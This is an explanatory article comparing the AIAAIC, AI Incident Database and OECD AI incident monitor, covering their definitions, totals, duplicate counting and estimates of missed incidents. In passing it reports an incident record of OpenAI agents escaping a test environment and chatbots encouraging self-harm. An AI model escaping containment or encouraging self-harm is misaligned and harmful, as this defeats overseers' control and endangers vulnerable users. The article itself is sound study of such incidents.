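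## How the totals compare with the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) has more than eight times as many entries as the AIAAIC Repository. AIM listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, while Wang and colleagues counted 2,249 AIAAIC records in June. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is smaller than both, with at most about 1,800 incidents. The three databases count different things, so the differences between their totals are a poor measure of how much harm each one covers.

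| | AIAAIC | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part | Events in which AI led to harm, or plausibly could |
| Unit | One entry per case, system or dataset | One incident, with any number of reports attached | One cluster of news articles |
| Collection | Editors and public submissions | Editors and public submissions | Language models that sort the news daily |
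| Concerns without an event | "Issue" entries in the same repository | "Issue" reports with no incident number | Hazards, included in the total |
| Latest figure | 2,249 records (17 June 2026) | Incident numbers up to 1783 (after 19 September 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (10 November 2026) |

AIM's total comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The best guide to AIID's total is its incident numbering. AIID's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached Incident 1697 by 19 September 2026, and AIID's *Large language model developers* page lists an Incident 1783. The highest number is an upper limit rather than an exact count, because editors who find a duplicate retire its number and redirect it to the surviving record.

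### What counts as an incident

Under the October 2026 editorial guide of the AI Incident Database (AIID), editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The harm can be alleged, since AIID doesn't rule on whether every claim is true. A near harm also qualifies if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is an incident if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

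The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

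The same event can therefore be an incident in one database and not in the other. In September 2026 the OECD's monitor recorded that a 15-year-old in Argentina had used ChatGPT to plan a possible school attack, and that police raided the teenager's home after an alert from the FBI. The monitor labels this a hazard because nobody was hurt. Under AIID's guide it could well be a near harm, and so an incident, because the police intervened from outside.

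Incidents also vary enormously in size, even within one database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a search of AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two incidents for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. But three of the 12 were composites, including one that drew on OpenAI's statement about its users, and the estimated number of harmful conversations in 2025 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. The number of incidents rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose at least 5,000-fold.

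### Why AIM is so much larger

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a monitoring service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes their most common label. The published procedure has no step at which a person approves a record.

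The OECD gives two figures for the output of this process, around 10 records a day and an average of 30. Recent totals fit the higher figure. AIM grew from about 17,048 records in mid-September to 18,935 on 10 November, or about 34 a day. Some of that growth may come from older cases, because the OECD is also reclassifying records from before November 2024, when it used an earlier machine-learning method. AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, or 1.6 a day, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

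Hazards make up a good part of the total. Six of 16 records that the OECD lists for 9 and 10 November are hazards, including a forecast of 800,000 job losses in Germany over 15 years and Norway's restrictions on new data centres. This sample is too small to estimate the overall share, but it shows that a hazard may have little to do with injury. The incidents also include a survey which found that 19.1% of American workers replaced by AI were later asked to return. AIID's editors would find it hard to accept the survey as an incident, because their guide requires a specific event.

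AIM can also give one event several records. It gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. The software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and a language model decides whether any belong together. This doesn't catch every duplicate. Records from 10 and 11 September both describe hostile groups, some of them in Yemen, using Anthropic's Claude for weapons work, and both probably stem from the same company disclosure. AIM can also put unrelated events in one record. A record from 4 September combines an escape by OpenAI's agents from a test environment with a copyright lawsuit.

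Under AIID's rules, a later article, lawsuit or regulator's response counts as another report on the same incident. Its editors can still count some harm twice, because the guide lets them record a whole campaign, such as a disinformation effort, as one incident and also record its parts as separate incidents.

### One false alarm in three databases

All three databases include the false gun alarm at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, on 20 October 2025, when a student was eating crisps outside the school after football practice. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* reports that eight police cars responded, although a person was supposed to verify the alert before anyone called the police.

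AIAAIC has an entry for the case, which Jiao and colleagues cite. AIID has one incident, number 1250, with three reports, including ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). AIM has at least one record, the OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), dated 24 October. AIM's software labelled it an incident because the false alert led directly to the search and handcuffing.

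The alarm adds one to AIAAIC's total, one to AIID's and at least one to AIM's. Counting AIID's reports instead of its incidents would give three. Adding the databases together without checking for duplicates would count the handcuffing of one student three or more times.

The difference between the counts could grow as the story develops. County officials called for a review of the system. If newspapers covered the review's findings months later, AIID's editors would add the articles to Incident 1250, whereas AIM might well open a new record. AIID treats a second false alarm as a new event, so when the same company's software reportedly raised one at Parkville High School, the database gave that case its own number, 1267, and a cross-reference.

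The databases also date events differently. AIID uses the day of the event where it can, AIM uses the day a news report appeared, and AIAAIC gives only a month or a year. A lag of even four days can move a case from the end of December into the next year's count. Where Allmendinger and colleagues could find both dates, the one in the database was a median of 117 days after the harm began.

### Studies that pool the databases

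To merge the three databases, Allmendinger and colleagues had to resolve many of these differences. They first joined records that shared a news link or an AIID number. They then used a language model to discard AIM records that reported no actual harm, or harm that AI played no part in causing. Next, they grouped records with similar wording that were dated within 45 days of each other, and used the model to identify which ones described the same event. They instructed it to keep records separate when unsure, because losing an incident to a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate.

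AIM had about 17,000 records in mid-September, but it supplied only 6,129 of the 9,001 merged incidents. The other records were hazards, irrelevant stories, duplicates, events from before 2016, or cases that AIAAIC or AIID already had. The 6,129 incidents are still more than twice the 2,872 from AIAAIC and AIID combined. AIM's size is therefore partly due to the many cases it includes that the human editors have not recorded, as well as to hazards and split records.

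The figures of 6,129 and 2,872 aren't quite comparable. Only AIM's records were screened for actual harm, so the 2,872 may include AIAAIC entries that would have failed that screening. But the 6,129 probably includes some duplicates, because the instruction was to keep records separate when a match was doubtful.

Jiao and colleagues also removed duplicates from their set of incidents involving children. They attribute 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents (86%) to AIM, 141 (11%) to AIAAIC and 47 (4%) to AIID. These shares depend on which copy of a duplicate the researchers keep. For example, if AIM and AIAAIC each had 100 cases and shared 60 of them, the merged set would contain 140 cases. Keeping AIM's copies would attribute 100 cases to AIM and 40 to AIAAIC, while keeping AIAAIC's copies would reverse the figures.

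AIID almost certainly has more cases involving children than the 47 credited to it. Judging by the titles Atherton lists, at least nine of the 148 incidents added in a single quarter, May to July 2026, involve alleged harm to children or teenagers. Jiao and colleagues may have collected their data before then, but 47 would still be surprisingly few for all of AIID's earlier years. The low count is easier to explain if many of AIID's cases were also in AIM or AIAAIC and the researchers credited them there.

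AIM supplies most of the incidents in both merged sets (68% and 86%). Findings from such studies therefore mainly reflect what AIM's news feed and software pick up, and AIAAIC's editorial choices have little influence on them.

### Estimating what the databases miss

Biologists use the overlap between two samples of animals to estimate how many they never caught. The same method, called capture-recapture, could in principle estimate how many AI incidents the databases miss. Suppose AIID has $n_1$ incidents, AIAAIC has $n_2$, and $m$ are in both. If the two find cases independently, AIID should have the same share of AIAAIC's cases as it has of all $N$ cases in the world:

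$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

No published figure for $m$ seems to exist, because Allmendinger and colleagues report AIAAIC and AIID together. The totals do show how much depends on it. AIID had issued about 1,700 incident numbers by mid-September, and AIAAIC had 2,249 records in June, which makes 3,949. The merged set has 2,872, so 1,077 disappeared along the way. If all of them were overlap, the formula would give

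$$N = \frac{1{,}700 \times 2{,}249}{1{,}077} \approx 3{,}550$$

But some of the AIAAIC records must have dropped out for other reasons, such as dating from before 2016. If 700 did, the overlap would be 377 and the estimate would double to about 7,000. Neither number is a useful estimate of AI harm.

Both are also lower than the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found once they included AIM. Leftover duplicates and weak cases may explain part of the gap, but the method should also give too low an estimate when both databases rely on the same press. Suppose 10,000 harmful events occur and newspapers cover 2,000 of them. If AIID and AIAAIC each record a random half of the 2,000 and none of the rest, each has 1,000 cases, 500 of which are in both. The formula then gives $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 / 500 = 2{,}000$, which is the number of events the newspapers covered. The estimate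 misses the other 8,000 because they have no effect on the overlap.

Famous cases lower the estimate further because both sets of editors are likely to record them. Specialisation raises it by reducing the overlap. For example, Atherton worked backwards through local coverage in Kosovo to collect incidents that foreign media had mostly ignored, and AIAAIC is less likely to have these. AIAAIC's entries on simple algorithms also raise the estimate because AIID wouldn't admit them, so a careful study would remove them first.

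A better estimate would need a second list that doesn't come from the news. Company filings are far too sparse to serve as that list. Companies had reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with filings to the US securities regulator.

### AIID's structure and AIAAIC's breadth

AIID suits researchers who want to recheck or reclassify cases. It stores the text of each source separately from the editors' summary, so a second team can code the same evidence, and it offers bulk exports of the data as it stood on a given date. AIAAIC reserved full downloads for premium members, at least in late 2023.

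Other organisations have built on AIID's records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents with labels from a harm taxonomy by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The labels distinguish tangible from intangible harm, and actual from potential harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts AIID's incidents by cause and type of risk, and classifies 51% of them as intentional.

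AIAAIC is more useful for finding cases that a strict definition would exclude, such as welfare scoring by a fixed formula or complaints about a product that hasn't hurt anyone. Its breadth also helped Wang and colleagues, who found about twice as many candidate cases of AI agent failures there as in AIID.

The difference in scope is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest. AIID's Incident 1697 concerns a California police officer who reportedly used licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. Many people would call that an abuse of police surveillance rather than an AI incident, and it would fit just as easily in AIAAIC.
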